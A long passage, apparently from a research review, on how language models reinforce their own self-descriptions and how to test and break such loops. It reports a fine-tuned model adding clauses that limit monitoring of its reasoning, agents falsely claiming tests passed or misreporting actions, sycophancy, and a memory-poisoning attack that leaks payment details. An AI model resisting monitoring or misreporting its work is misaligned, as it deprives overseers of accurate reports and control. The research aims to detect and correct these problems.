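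The effect also doesn't depend on the text being about the model. When the researchers presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam, Llama 3.1 8B still shifted by 16.5 points, compared with 22.0 when they were its own replies. Entries in the model's own thought record shifted it by only 13.8 points. The replies apparently had more influence because they were in the assistant turn, not because they used the word "I". The models' judgments about other people also changed, including judgments about someone who never appeared in the training.

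Another check weakens the claim that the models had acquired a belief. Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something." In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer specifically favored the trained belief. Much of what the model had learned was a preference for certain kinds of sentences in any situation, though that preference still changed how it handled factual questions.

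Training a model to make an explicit claim about its identity can similarly change the preferences it expresses. *Consciousness Cluster*, a summary of a 2026 paper, describes training GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples of an AI that claims to be conscious and to have feelings. The model then expressed preferences that were not in the examples, such as wanting persistent memory and disliking having its reasoning monitored. When asked to contribute to a proposal for such monitoring, it sometimes added clauses limiting the monitoring. Most of the tests measured the model's stated preferences rather than its actions. The effects were weaker in two open models. A system prompt telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a stronger effect than the training.

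Training on a self-description can also make the description out of date. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models trained to describe their own tendencies became much better at predicting them, but the training changed those tendencies. Comparing such a model's self-descriptions with its behavior before training therefore overstates their accuracy.

### Copying a trait for many rounds

These experiments involved one round of training on text chosen by researchers. A loop needs the trained model to write the next round's data.

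If each model copied its predecessor perfectly, further rounds of training would change nothing. A model that calls itself a double-checker in 45% of its replies would produce training data with the claim in 45% of examples, and the next model would make the claim at the same rate. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, or f(f(x)) = f(x), as with rounding a number to the nearest ten.

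Small samples add chance variation. With 30 replies, the share that contain the claim would typically be off by:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 30) ≈ 0.09

That is 9 percentage points in either direction, compared with 1.6 for a sample of 1,000. Like the early draws from Pólya's urn, these errors carry forward but are not biased in either direction.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models behave this way. They trained an initial model on a few examples of one of seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment (risky advice), hatred of humanity, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, mystical bliss, or pessimism about Nvidia's stock. This model wrote the training data for the next model, which wrote the data for the one after it, and so on. Most of the traits concern tone or opinion. Hopelessness comes closest to a self-narrative, with one example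 reading "Even a coin flip would be more reliable than me."

GPT-4o mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if any model from the fourth round onwards scored at least 15 points above the seeded model:

max over j ≥ 4 of [score(model j) − score(seeded model)] ≥ 15

They compared three kinds of training:

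| Training | What each new model learned from | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | Its predecessor's answers to people seeking advice | The trait held steady or faded |
| Documents | Free-form texts by its predecessor | The trait held steady or faded, but grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Preferences | Pairs that ranked its predecessor's answer above the initial model's | The trait often grew if training continued from the previous model, but rarely if it restarted from the initial one |

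In the chat-reply runs, whether a trait grew depended on tiny details. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 replies per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell to almost nothing by the sixth round. Larger samples made traits more stable but not stronger, and bliss persisted for at least 20 rounds. The document runs were similar. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50. This pattern is roughly what chance variation in small samples would produce.

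The researchers then repeated chat runs in which the trait had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that started from the same seeded model, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained the seeded model. The second figure probably understates how reliably the trait grows. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised the seeded model's score from about 5 to about 40, so many retrained models may have had almost no trait to amplify.

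Hopelessness also grew again from the same seeded model in 36 of 60 runs, compared with 7 of 110 for all the other traits combined. Hopelessness is the trait most like a self-description, so the fact that its growth was the most repeatable is some evidence for a loop. However, the models that became more hopeless often ended up repeating "I'm sorry, I'm sorry", and a habit of repeating phrases could produce that without any change in how the model describes itself.

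When training on a model's own chat replies and documents strengthened a trait, the model's text usually became less coherent. One model scored nearly the maximum for superstitious optimism by writing mostly lucky emoji, which a developer would be sure to notice. Sycophancy was harder to spot because some models still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication.

Roe and colleagues use "idempotent" loosely, since a trait that fades is changing. They suggest that copying loses information. Most runs also restarted each round from the initial model, so the model would revert to its initial habits wherever the new data failed to convey a trait. Their experiments were small and used only one-turn prompts and the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, so large commercial training runs may behave differently. Still, this is the most direct test of whether traits amplify by themselves,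 and they mostly did not.

### Why preference training was different

The preference runs used direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to the same answer, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. β controls how strongly the method discourages departures from the starting model. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

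The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, to represent users who always prefer the newest version. Since the trait was the main difference between the two, each round pushed the model further towards it. When each round continued from the previous one, optimism and bliss grew strongly, hatred of humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The text usually stayed coherent, though sentences became very short.

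When each round restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. If one round doubles the odds that a reply shows a trait, five successive rounds multiply the odds by 32, but a fifth round that restarts from the initial model only doubles them.

Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification comes mostly from continual training. But when they trained Qwen3-4B on its own documents without ever restarting, no trait grew significantly, which suggests that continual training is not enough without a preference.

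### What selection adds

In practice, the preference can come from users. Suppose that a share p of a model's replies contain "I've double-checked everything". Users see two replies at a time and keep one for training. When only one of them contains the claim, they keep that one with probability q. The share among the replies they keep is:

p(next) = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

If q is 1/2, the share stays at p, as with perfect copying. But a preference too weak to notice in any one comparison can spread a rare claim to most replies over repeated rounds. If q is 0.6 and the claim starts in 10% of replies, its share rises to 11.8% after one round, 43% after ten and 85% after twenty.

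Users usually can't see whether a model checked its work. If they like being told that it did, training on the responses they choose will make that claim more common without making checking more common. Later models could then describe themselves as careful in new conversations, which would look like a stable trait even though users had selected only for the claim.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) gave an early proof that retraining on selected outputs is a hidden form of preference training. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add that users' tastes may move towards what the model produces. In their analysis, any output with a large enough initial advantage can then take over completely, which they call "winner lock-in". Their experiments used images and news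 text, not self-descriptions.

Data from outside the loop limits the effect. In the example above, if half of each round's data came from a fixed source with the claim in 10% of texts, the claim's share would level off at about 12%. It would stay above 10% because the users' preference would still affect the other half. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which real data steadies the process but outputs still move towards what users prefer.

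Selection can also act directly on what a model says about itself. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained five small models on questions such as "Do you want to continue existing?" Each model wrote four answers to a question, and an unchanged copy of it scored them for how humanlike they were. Training favored the higher-scoring answers, and the models came to express feelings and intentions more strongly. But the researchers had written the scoring rules, and they could push comparison models towards machine-like answers by reversing the reward, so the direction of the change came from them rather than from anything the models had discovered about themselves.

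### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a habit of mentioning goblins spread through several generations of the company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same task.

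The habit also spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more common, some of those outputs became examples for later training, and the next model used the words even more. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and an investigation identified related habits of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

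The evidence for the reward's role is strong, but it is less clear how much the reused outputs contributed, because OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without them. The habit was also stylistic, and "goblin" is easy to search for. A phrase like "I've double-checked" would be harder to trace because it is often appropriate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them.

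## How to tell whether a loop is present

If a language model working as a research assistant ends reply after reply with "I always check my sources", the cause could be a self-confirming loop, its training, the system prompt or the user. Collecting more transcripts won't identify the cause, because early and late claims will occur together whichever it is.

To confirm a loop, a tester has to change the model's earlier claim and hold everything else fixed. Other measurements can only suggest where to look. The trace statistic shows that a behavior persists, and the internal position measured in *The Assistant Axis* shows that a model's persona has moved, but neither shows why.

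### Replaying a conversation with edited history

The most direct experiment on models is in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. Li and colleagues gave five models 627 tasks, such as solving a math problem or writing a database query. A simulated user revealed each task piece by piece, and the model replied at every turn. The researchers then replayed the recorded user messages, but replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", a step called neutralization. The model wrote its final reply again, and they scored it by the usual rules for that task.

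Neutralization raised the average score by .027, from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 2,973 conversations. This average combines larger gains and losses. Scores rose by .223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by .133 on programming tasks. Neutralization helped four of the models but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by .149. An earlier reply can contain a mistaken assumption or a useful draft, so removing it can help or hurt.

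Averages can hide lock-in in the same way, so a test of self-descriptions should also report how far apart the conversations end up.

Neutralization also shortens the context, which could improve performance by itself. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In a subset of 264 conversations, the length-matched version raised scores by .068 and the short version by .069, so shortening the context does not explain the gain.

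A model may still respond to the strangeness of a long run of "Acknowledged". Even ordinary filler can have an effect. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave a model notes that recommended wrong answers and found that adding unrelated sentences about everyday topics lowered its error rate by 4 to 7 percentage points. A careful tester would try at least two kinds of neutral text and check that they give similar results.

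### Changing one reply at a time

Replacing the whole history does not show which reply mattered, so Li and colleagues replaced each earlier reply separately. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. After each replacement, they replayed the later user messages and let the model rewrite its later replies.

At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations. In the average conversation, 58% of replacements left the score unchanged, 32% raised it and 11% lowered it. A reply's distance from the end had almost no relationship to its influence.

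The 63.7% figure probably overstates how often an earlier reply caused the failure. The researchers had chosen conversations that went badly, and some might have gone better on a second attempt without any edit. Each conversation had about six edited versions. If an unedited rerun improved the result 10% of the time, the chance of at least one improvement in six independent attempts would be:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

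The 10% is invented, and the comparison needs a real figure. Li and colleagues compared the edited versions with the original score, not with an unedited rerun. They set the temperature to 0, which reduces random variation but doesn't eliminate it. They took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it three times in total. Only 43 of these edits (71.7%) helped every time, hurt every time or made no difference every time.

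Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include the missing control. They return a failed agent to an earlier step, replace one action and let it continue five times. They also return it to the same step and let it continue five times with its original action. They measure the edit's effect as the difference between the two success rates. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, a 2026 study of agents playing a social deduction game, runs the unedited control twice, which shows how much results vary when nothing has changed.

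For the research assistant, the control would leave "I always check my sources" in place and regenerate all the later replies. The edited version would differ only in that sentence.

Editing one statement at a time can also miss a loop. Suppose the assistant made its claim in turns 2 and 5, and either statement is enough to make the claim recur. Removing it from only one of those turns would have no effect because the other still contains it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses the general problem of interacting steps by averaging each step's effect over many combinations of the others. If there are only a few self-descriptions, a tester can try removing every combination of them.

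### How users react

Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed, so their experiment leaves out any effect that passes through the user. If the assistant had never claimed to have checked its sources, a real user might not have written, "Since you've checked this, I'll put it in my report." A replay that removes the claim still includes that message. The model can then infer the claim from the user's words, and the test will underestimate how much the claim mattered.

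An experiment can include these reactions only if the user can respond to the edit. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with mental health problems. When a chatbot's reply first scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behavior, they split the conversation into two branches. One kept the reply and the other replaced it with a safer version, and the simulated user continued in both. The branch with the safer reply stayed about 0.4 points less concerning over the next five turns, and the difference showed no clear sign of fading.

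That result combines the effect of the chatbot's own words with the effect of the user's changed replies. The combined effect is useful for learning what happens in actual use, but testing whether the model is taking its own words as evidence requires fixed user messages. Neither experiment measured claims about identity.

### A worked example with self-descriptions

The same method can test a self-narrative. Suppose a tester has 200 ten-turn conversations with the research assistant, which has no search tool. The tester keeps the system prompt and the final question the same, generates the last reply under four conditions, and counts how often it claims to have checked sources. All the figures here are invented:

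| What the model reads before the final question | Replies that repeat the claim |
|---|---|
| The full history | 60% |
| The same history, with another assistant named as the source of the claims | 40% |
| The same history, with neutral text of equal length in place of the claims | 25% |
| A fresh context | 20% |

The full history produces 40 percentage points more claims than a fresh context. The tester can split this excess by subtracting each row from the one above:

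- **Ownership:** 60 − 40 = 20 points
- **Content:** 40 − 25 = 15 points
- **The rest:** 25 − 20 = 5 points

The 20% in a fresh context reflects the model's training and the system prompt, and running that condition without the system prompt would help separate the two. The 5 points come from the rest of the conversation, such as its topic, its length and the user's messages. The other 35 points depend on the earlier claims. Of these, 15 remain when the claims appear to come from another assistant, so those may come from the model copying a phrase. The remaining 20 appear only when the claims seem to be the model's own.

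The drop from 60% to 40% could come from the change of subject rather than the change of author, because when another assistant says "I always check my sources", the sentence describes that assistant. A test of ordinary facts would not have this problem. A fifth condition could keep the subject the same by having an outside reviewer say of this assistant, "It always checks its sources." If the reviewer had seen the logs, a model that weighed evidence well should respond more to the reviewer's statement than to its own, because the reviewer would be a better source.

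Testers also have to decide how to indicate that the model wrote a text. Naming the model as author was not enough to produce leniency in the study by Khullar and colleagues, but *Who Flips?* (2026) found an effect from such a label alone. On average, models abandoned their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when told they had written the opposing argument than when the same argument had no named author. The increase ranged from 18.7 points in a small Qwen model to 2.9 in a larger one. Testers should therefore vary the label and the text's position in the conversation separately.

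Ni's experiment is the nearest real counterpart to the example, and it found almost no ownership effect. A Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions and then read a note naming a wrong answer. Placing the model's own correct reasoning and answer before the note reduced the note's effect by 22.3 percentage points. The same text reduced the effect by 22.2 points when the prompt attributed it to another participant, while filler of equal length had no detectable effect. Each condition had its own control without the note. The study tested only one model and did not test self-descriptions, and Ni could not rule out an ownership effect of five points.

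Edited histories are also less reliable when a model can tell that it did not write the planted text. Wang and colleagues found that some models can sometimes do this.

The four conditions measure only one pass through the cycle. To find out whether the effect compounds, the tester could plant one, three or five claims and see whether the rate keeps rising. The tester could also let the edited and unedited conversations continue for ten more turns. If the difference disappears after two turns, the claim carries over briefly but does not sustain itself.

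### Removing and restoring memories

A tester can check whether a stored self-description affects an agent by saving the agent's state and running it from that point with and without the memory entry. If an effect disappears when the entry is removed, it should return when the entry is restored. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, made 1,041 such comparisons with an agent that performed simulated household tasks. The entry made no measurable difference in 86.9% of them. An entry's similarity to the current situation had almost no correlation with how much it helped, so frequent retrieval is a poor sign of influence.

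An entry's wording can also mislead. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories. One looked suspicious but was harmless, while another looked routine but led the agent to send payment details to an attacker. Only neutralizing the routine-looking entry prevented the leak. The method rewrites one entry at a time, removing the suspect part and keeping the useful facts. Applied to a self-description, it would change "The assistant verified the town's population before answering" to "The assistant answered a question about the town's population."

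Ordinary usage logs cannot replace such tests if the software always retrieves the same number of entries. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, a 2026 paper, proves that the success or failure of such runs does not determine how much any single entry contributed. If the agent always retrieves five entries, and its expected score is a baseline plus the value of each retrieved entry, then adding 1 to every entry's value and subtracting 5 from the baseline gives the same predictions. The tester therefore has to vary the number of retrieved entries on purpose.

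Duplicate entries cause the same problem as repeated claims in a conversation. Guo and colleagues point out that removing one of two entries with the same content may have no effect. The agent that ran its tests once could have a log entry, a reflection, a summary and a profile line about that run, so the tester would need to remove every text that describes the agent as careful.

Finding every stored copy of a message can be difficult. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a system that wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns and used older memories to write new ones. Deleting the original message did not delete the memories derived from it, and the memory software also saved the text of deleted entries in a history table.

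Comparing an agent with one that never had the entry works even if deleting the entry leaves traces. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave agents an invented secret and then deleted the record of it. One query still recovered the secret from a Qwen agent about two-thirds of the time, but never from matching agents that had not received it.

### Tracing a claim to its first source

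Removing an entry shows whether it affects the agent, but not whether the agent is right to rely on it. To find that out, the tester has to trace the claim from the profile line back through the summary and the reflection to the log, if there is one.

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, turn this into a rule. They represent each text in memory as a point, with an arrow to it from every text that it depends on. The roots are recognized sources that depend on nothing else in the memory, such as a tool log or a message from the user. Two entries, u and v, count as independent only if each has at least one root and they have none in common:

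roots(u) ≠ ∅, roots(v) ≠ ∅, and roots(u) ∩ roots(v) = ∅

The reflection, summary and profile line about the test run all come from one log entry, so they count as one piece of evidence. Treating such texts as independent is what He and Yu call "false corroboration". If the research assistant's profile says that the assistant verifies sources, and the only basis is the assistant's own unsupported remark, the claim has no recognized root and cannot corroborate anything.

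The rule is so strict that two summaries of ten events each would fail if they shared a single event. It also doesn't establish that a root is accurate. He and Yu tested their system on 24 cases they wrote by hand, not on a working agent.

A tester tracing a claim should compare each version with the one before it. In an example from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), memory software changed "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" to "Alice's clearance is admin". The new version omits the speaker and adds a permission that nobody had mentioned. The tester can make this comparison only if the software keeps the earlier versions and records which text each one came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence, recommends keeping a memory's origin, revisions and later uses open to inspection.

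### Comparing claims with logs

A claim about past behavior should be traceable to a record of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log showed that it had only read files and searched the text of the tests, without ever running them.

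If an agent doesn't mention running the tests, we can't safely conclude that it didn't run them, because the average report included only about one action in eleven.

Testers also need to verify automated checks. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge 99 claims against the logs, it accepted 67% of them, while a person who read the same material accepted 36%. A tester who relied on the model would have credited agents with much work that the logs did not support.

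The log should also come from software that records commands independently of the agent. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported searching a cloud region in Montreal when its command specified Ashburn. If the agent had written the log itself, the log might have contained the same error.

### Asking the model

A tester could also ask the assistant why it keeps saying that it checks its sources. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets two conditions for trusting the answer: it must be accurate, and it must have been caused by what it describes. The second condition is needed because a model could give the right explanation just by repeating one that was common in its training data.

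Such answers can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their own behavior helped other models predict it. The best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. If the assistant answers that it was staying consistent with its earlier replies, the tester can check that hypothesis with a replay.

A model's answer about itself does not replace a replay of the conversation. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that a change in framing could alter a model's reports about its state even when the state had not functionally changed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that explanations can differ between runs with the same input, so one answer is not enough. Twenty answers from the same conversation would show how much the answers vary, but they would not be twenty independent pieces of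 evidence.

Asking whether the model wrote a passage is also unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything in records of programming tasks, including most of its own successful work. The question also prompts a new self-description, so the tester should ask it in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, as Ding and colleagues did.

### False alarms and sample size

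In the worked example, the 5 points left over could easily be due to chance. A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent runs per condition that a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Comparison | Difference | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
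| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 94 |
| 40% and 25% | 15 points | 149 |
| 25% and 20% | 5 points | 1,090 |

With 200 runs per condition, the 95% range for ownership would be about 10 to 30 points. For the remainder it would be about −3 to 13, which includes zero.

Repeating the same conversation gives less information than testing new ones. If results from the same conversation have a correlation of ρ, then N runs, with m from each conversation, are worth about N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent runs. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 runs from ten conversations are worth about 92 independent runs, while 1,000 runs from 200 conversations are worth about 714. Using the same conversations in every condition helps because differences between conversations then partly cancel out.

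Testing many self-descriptions at once increases the risk of a false alarm. If a tester checks 20 independent claims at the 5% level and none is part of a loop, the tester still has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent loop. Canale and Soulis corrected for this when they compared how well 13 models repaired failed runs. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after the correction.

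A large sample can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports left out more actions in sessions where developers later corrected the agent's code. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was only 1.6 percentage points, too small to help anyone spot a bad session.

The tester should decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter. Li and colleagues tried ignoring changes of .01 or less on tasks with continuous scores, and the number of conversations that an edit improved fell only from 151 to 148. For a loop, the threshold should apply to the effect at the end of the longest conversation the tester cares about. An effect of two points after one turn may not matter in a short chat, but it could matter in an agent that runs for hundreds of turns if each new claim adds to the effect.

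## How to break a loop, and what each remedy costs

A self-confirming loop lasts only as long as the model keeps reading and relying on its own description of itself. An operator can remove the description from the conversation, add an instruction that outweighs it, control what enters memory, or train the model to rely less on its own words. Editing one conversation is the easiest remedy to undo, while retraining the model affects every user.

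### Removing text from the conversation

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested how much of the history a model needs. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had four models, including GPT-5.2, write replies from different parts of the history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one based on the full history:

| What the model read besides the new message | Quality compared with the full history |
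|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| Only the last exchange | Often as good |
| Only the user's messages | Slightly worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The summaries and the last exchange took up about an eighth of the full context. They were enough partly because 36.4% of users' later messages made sense on their own. The study shows that an operator can often remove history and still get helpful replies, but it measured only helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether removing history breaks a loop.

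Keeping only the last exchange is a poor way to break a loop. If the research assistant ends every reply with "As always, I've verified this", the last exchange will include that sentence. Keeping only the user's messages removes it unless the user has repeated it.

A summary can preserve the assistant's claim about itself. If the assistant wrote, "The population was 4,210. I always check my sources," a faithful summary might be "The assistant gave a population of 4,210 and confirmed its sources." *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) examined the same problem for mistakes about tasks. When the researchers told a model to condense conversations faithfully, none of its 340 summaries flagged an error by the assistant. On 107 database problems, GPT-5.4 mini scored 53.3% with the summaries and 56.1% with the full history.

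The researchers got better results with a method called AC3, which rebuilds the context instead of condensing it. A separate model first lists what the user wants, using only the user's messages and the system prompt, and then checks the assistant's earlier work against the list. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the list, a note of the work that was correct, and the user's latest message. On the same database problems, this raised the score to 75.7%.

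This remedy depends on keeping the assistant's replies from the model that writes the list. When that model could see them, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on math problems and from 53% to 11% on programming problems. Telling it to ignore the replies did not close the gap. These were single runs on small sets of problems, but the drops were large. An operator rebuilding a self-description in the same way would start from the system prompt, the list of available tools and the logs, before any model reads what the assistant wrote about itself.

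Huang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to drop the assistant's replies. It uses the length of the conversation, the type of request and numbers that represent the text's meaning to estimate how likely the judge is to prefer a reply based on the full history. The software then calculates:

score = P(full history wins) − λ × (length of assistant's replies / average length)

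The method keeps the model's earlier replies if the score reaches a threshold, and λ sets how heavily length counts against them. This retained over 99% of the performance of keeping the full history while using 87% of the tokens. But the classifier learned to predict which reply a judge would prefer. To catch a loop, it would need training on cases where removing a reply changed what the model later claimed about itself.

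Replacing old replies with filler can cause a model to give a new false account of its past. When Huang and colleagues filled one history with unrelated text, GPT-5.2 treated the text as its own and apologized because "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". A bland but plausible replacement, such as "The assistant answered the question", should be less likely to cause this.

The main drawback of removing replies is that it also removes useful material. AC3 kept five of the 66 passages tracked in its study, and none of those that had been helping the model. Agents that use tools can lose even more. In simulated telecom support calls, agents with the full history succeeded 68% to 79% of the time. Without the assistant's turns, which held all the results of the diagnostic checks, every model scored zero because the agents repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps. AC3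 scored 7 to 12 percentage points below the full history on these calls, though differences of that size could be due to chance. Operators should therefore keep tool results and, where possible, cut only the sentences in which the assistant describes itself.

### Reminders and corrections

An operator can also leave the history alone and add an instruction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared when to remind a model of its persona and what the reminder should contain. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with symptoms of ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated the symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The scores started at about 26 to 28 and fell as the persona faded:

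| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.6 | None |
| Full persona description | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona description | When drift was detected | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences | When drift was detected | 10.6 | 27% |
| Instruction about specific behaviors | When drift was detected | 18.9 | 87% |

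Giving reminders only when signs of drift appeared had no clear advantage over giving them on a fixed schedule, so a reminder's content seems to matter more than its timing. In the most successful condition, a separate model compared the student's recent behavior with its behavior at the start and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. For the research assistant, an equivalent reminder would be "For each figure, name the document it came from, or state that you have none", rather than a general one like "Remember to be honest."

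The 87% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the same 18 ratings guided the instructions and measured their success. Running the extra model also adds cost. Because the instructions aimed to match the model's behavior after four turns, a persona that was wrong from the start would have stayed wrong. The experiment tested a persona that fades, whereas a loop strengthens one, so it is only indirect evidence that specific instructions would break a loop.

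The software showed each reminder to the model for one reply and then removed it, so copies did not build up in the context. This is sensible because a correction can repeat the claim it corrects. For example, "You do not always check your sources" repeats much of "I always check my sources", so it gives the model another phrase to copy. A later summary might also drop the "not".

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* again provides the closest test of this problem. One version of AC3 adds corrections but leaves the assistant's mistakes in view, while another removes the mistakes. With GPT-5 mini, the version that removes them scored 5 to 12 percentage points higher on programming problems and 7 to 16 points higher on database problems, mostly in single runs. With three other models and many more conversations, the two versions' average scores differed by less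 than 1.5 points. A mistake left in view may therefore still do some harm after it is corrected, but apparently not much in most models. The test covered mistakes in tasks, and a model's descriptions of itself might have different effects.

The operator can avoid the risk of quoting the old claim by stating the underlying fact in new words, such as "This assistant has no search tool, and its figures come from memory." A tester could compare this with a correction that quotes the claim.

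A correction can also wear off. Ortega and colleagues open their report with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food AI answers a user's question by offering cheeseburgers. The user says the menu is tacos, and the AI agrees, but it offers cheeseburgers again when the user repeats the question. Important corrections therefore belong in the system prompt, which the software resends on every turn.

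Other measures also leave the old text in place. Reasoning before each answer protected some models from their own earlier errors. Activation capping can keep a model's persona near its default, but the operator needs access to the model's internals.

### Rules for memory

An entry in memory should record who wrote it, which text it came from, and whether anyone has checked it. But *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that recording the author alone may not help. In the experiment, five models started with a store of ten records about an invented company, nine of which contained a false figure. At each of 150 steps, a model read eight random records, answered a question about the company, and added its answer to the store. The store usually ended up either mostly true or almost entirely false.

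Labeling each record with its source did not reduce how often the false figure took over. The researchers conclude that such labels help only if they correlate with truth, which they did not in this experiment. "Written by the assistant" is therefore less useful than a label that records whether the claim was checked, such as "confirmed by the test log of March 3" or "never checked".

When several entries come from one event, the software should also retrieve only one of them, preferably the log entry, so that copies don't count as separate sources. This matters most if the software accepts new entries only when they agree with what it has already stored. Chen and colleagues tried a filter that accepted only answers that agreed with the majority. When one record in ten was false at the start, the filter helped or made no difference in all five models. When nine in ten were false, it kept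 out true answers, and every model's store ended up 99.3% false. Four notes describing an agent as careful could cause a similar filter to reject an accurate note that the agent had skipped its tests.

Early correction works better than late correction. A true record added to a store of n records changes the share of false ones as follows:

new share = old share × n / (n + 1)

Adding a true record lowers the share of false records more when it is done early. If nine of ten records are false, one more true record lowers the false share from 90% to 82%. If 144 of 160 are false, it lowers the share only to 89.4%. When Chen and colleagues made 15 of the 150 new records true, the false figure took over in 20% of runs if the true records came first, 33% if they were spread out, and 40% if they came last. With no true records, it took over in 47% of runs. Each rate comes from only 15 runs, but the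 conditions ranked the same way in a repeat with 220 runs per condition.

These figures are not a direct guide to ordinary memory software. How often the false figure took over changed by up to 50 percentage points when records were chosen by similarity instead of at random. The store also never deleted anything, and it held facts about a company, not about the model.

Memory should also keep observed events separate from interpretations. "Ran the tests before 14 of 20 submissions" is a better record than "careful", because it includes the six times the agent did not run them. Wang and colleagues' method saves past runs but discards guidance. Across nine combinations of model and task, it succeeded 59.9% of the time on average, compared with 53.5% when agents retrieved past runs without such guidance and 49.0% when they retrieved only saved guidance. It also needed the fewest model calls.

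Even an accurate log can lack the evidence that would correct a mistake. In an example from Du, an agent wrongly concludes that a software service always fails with a certain setting. It then avoids that setting and never finds out that the setting works.

Giving a stored entry an expiry date can force a new test of it. The period should run from the last time someone checked the entry, not the last time the software retrieved it, since frequent use does not make a claim more accurate. This occasionally means repeating work, and true information is lost if nobody retests an expired entry. Du considers expiry dates, confidence scores and checks for contradictions necessary but still underdeveloped.

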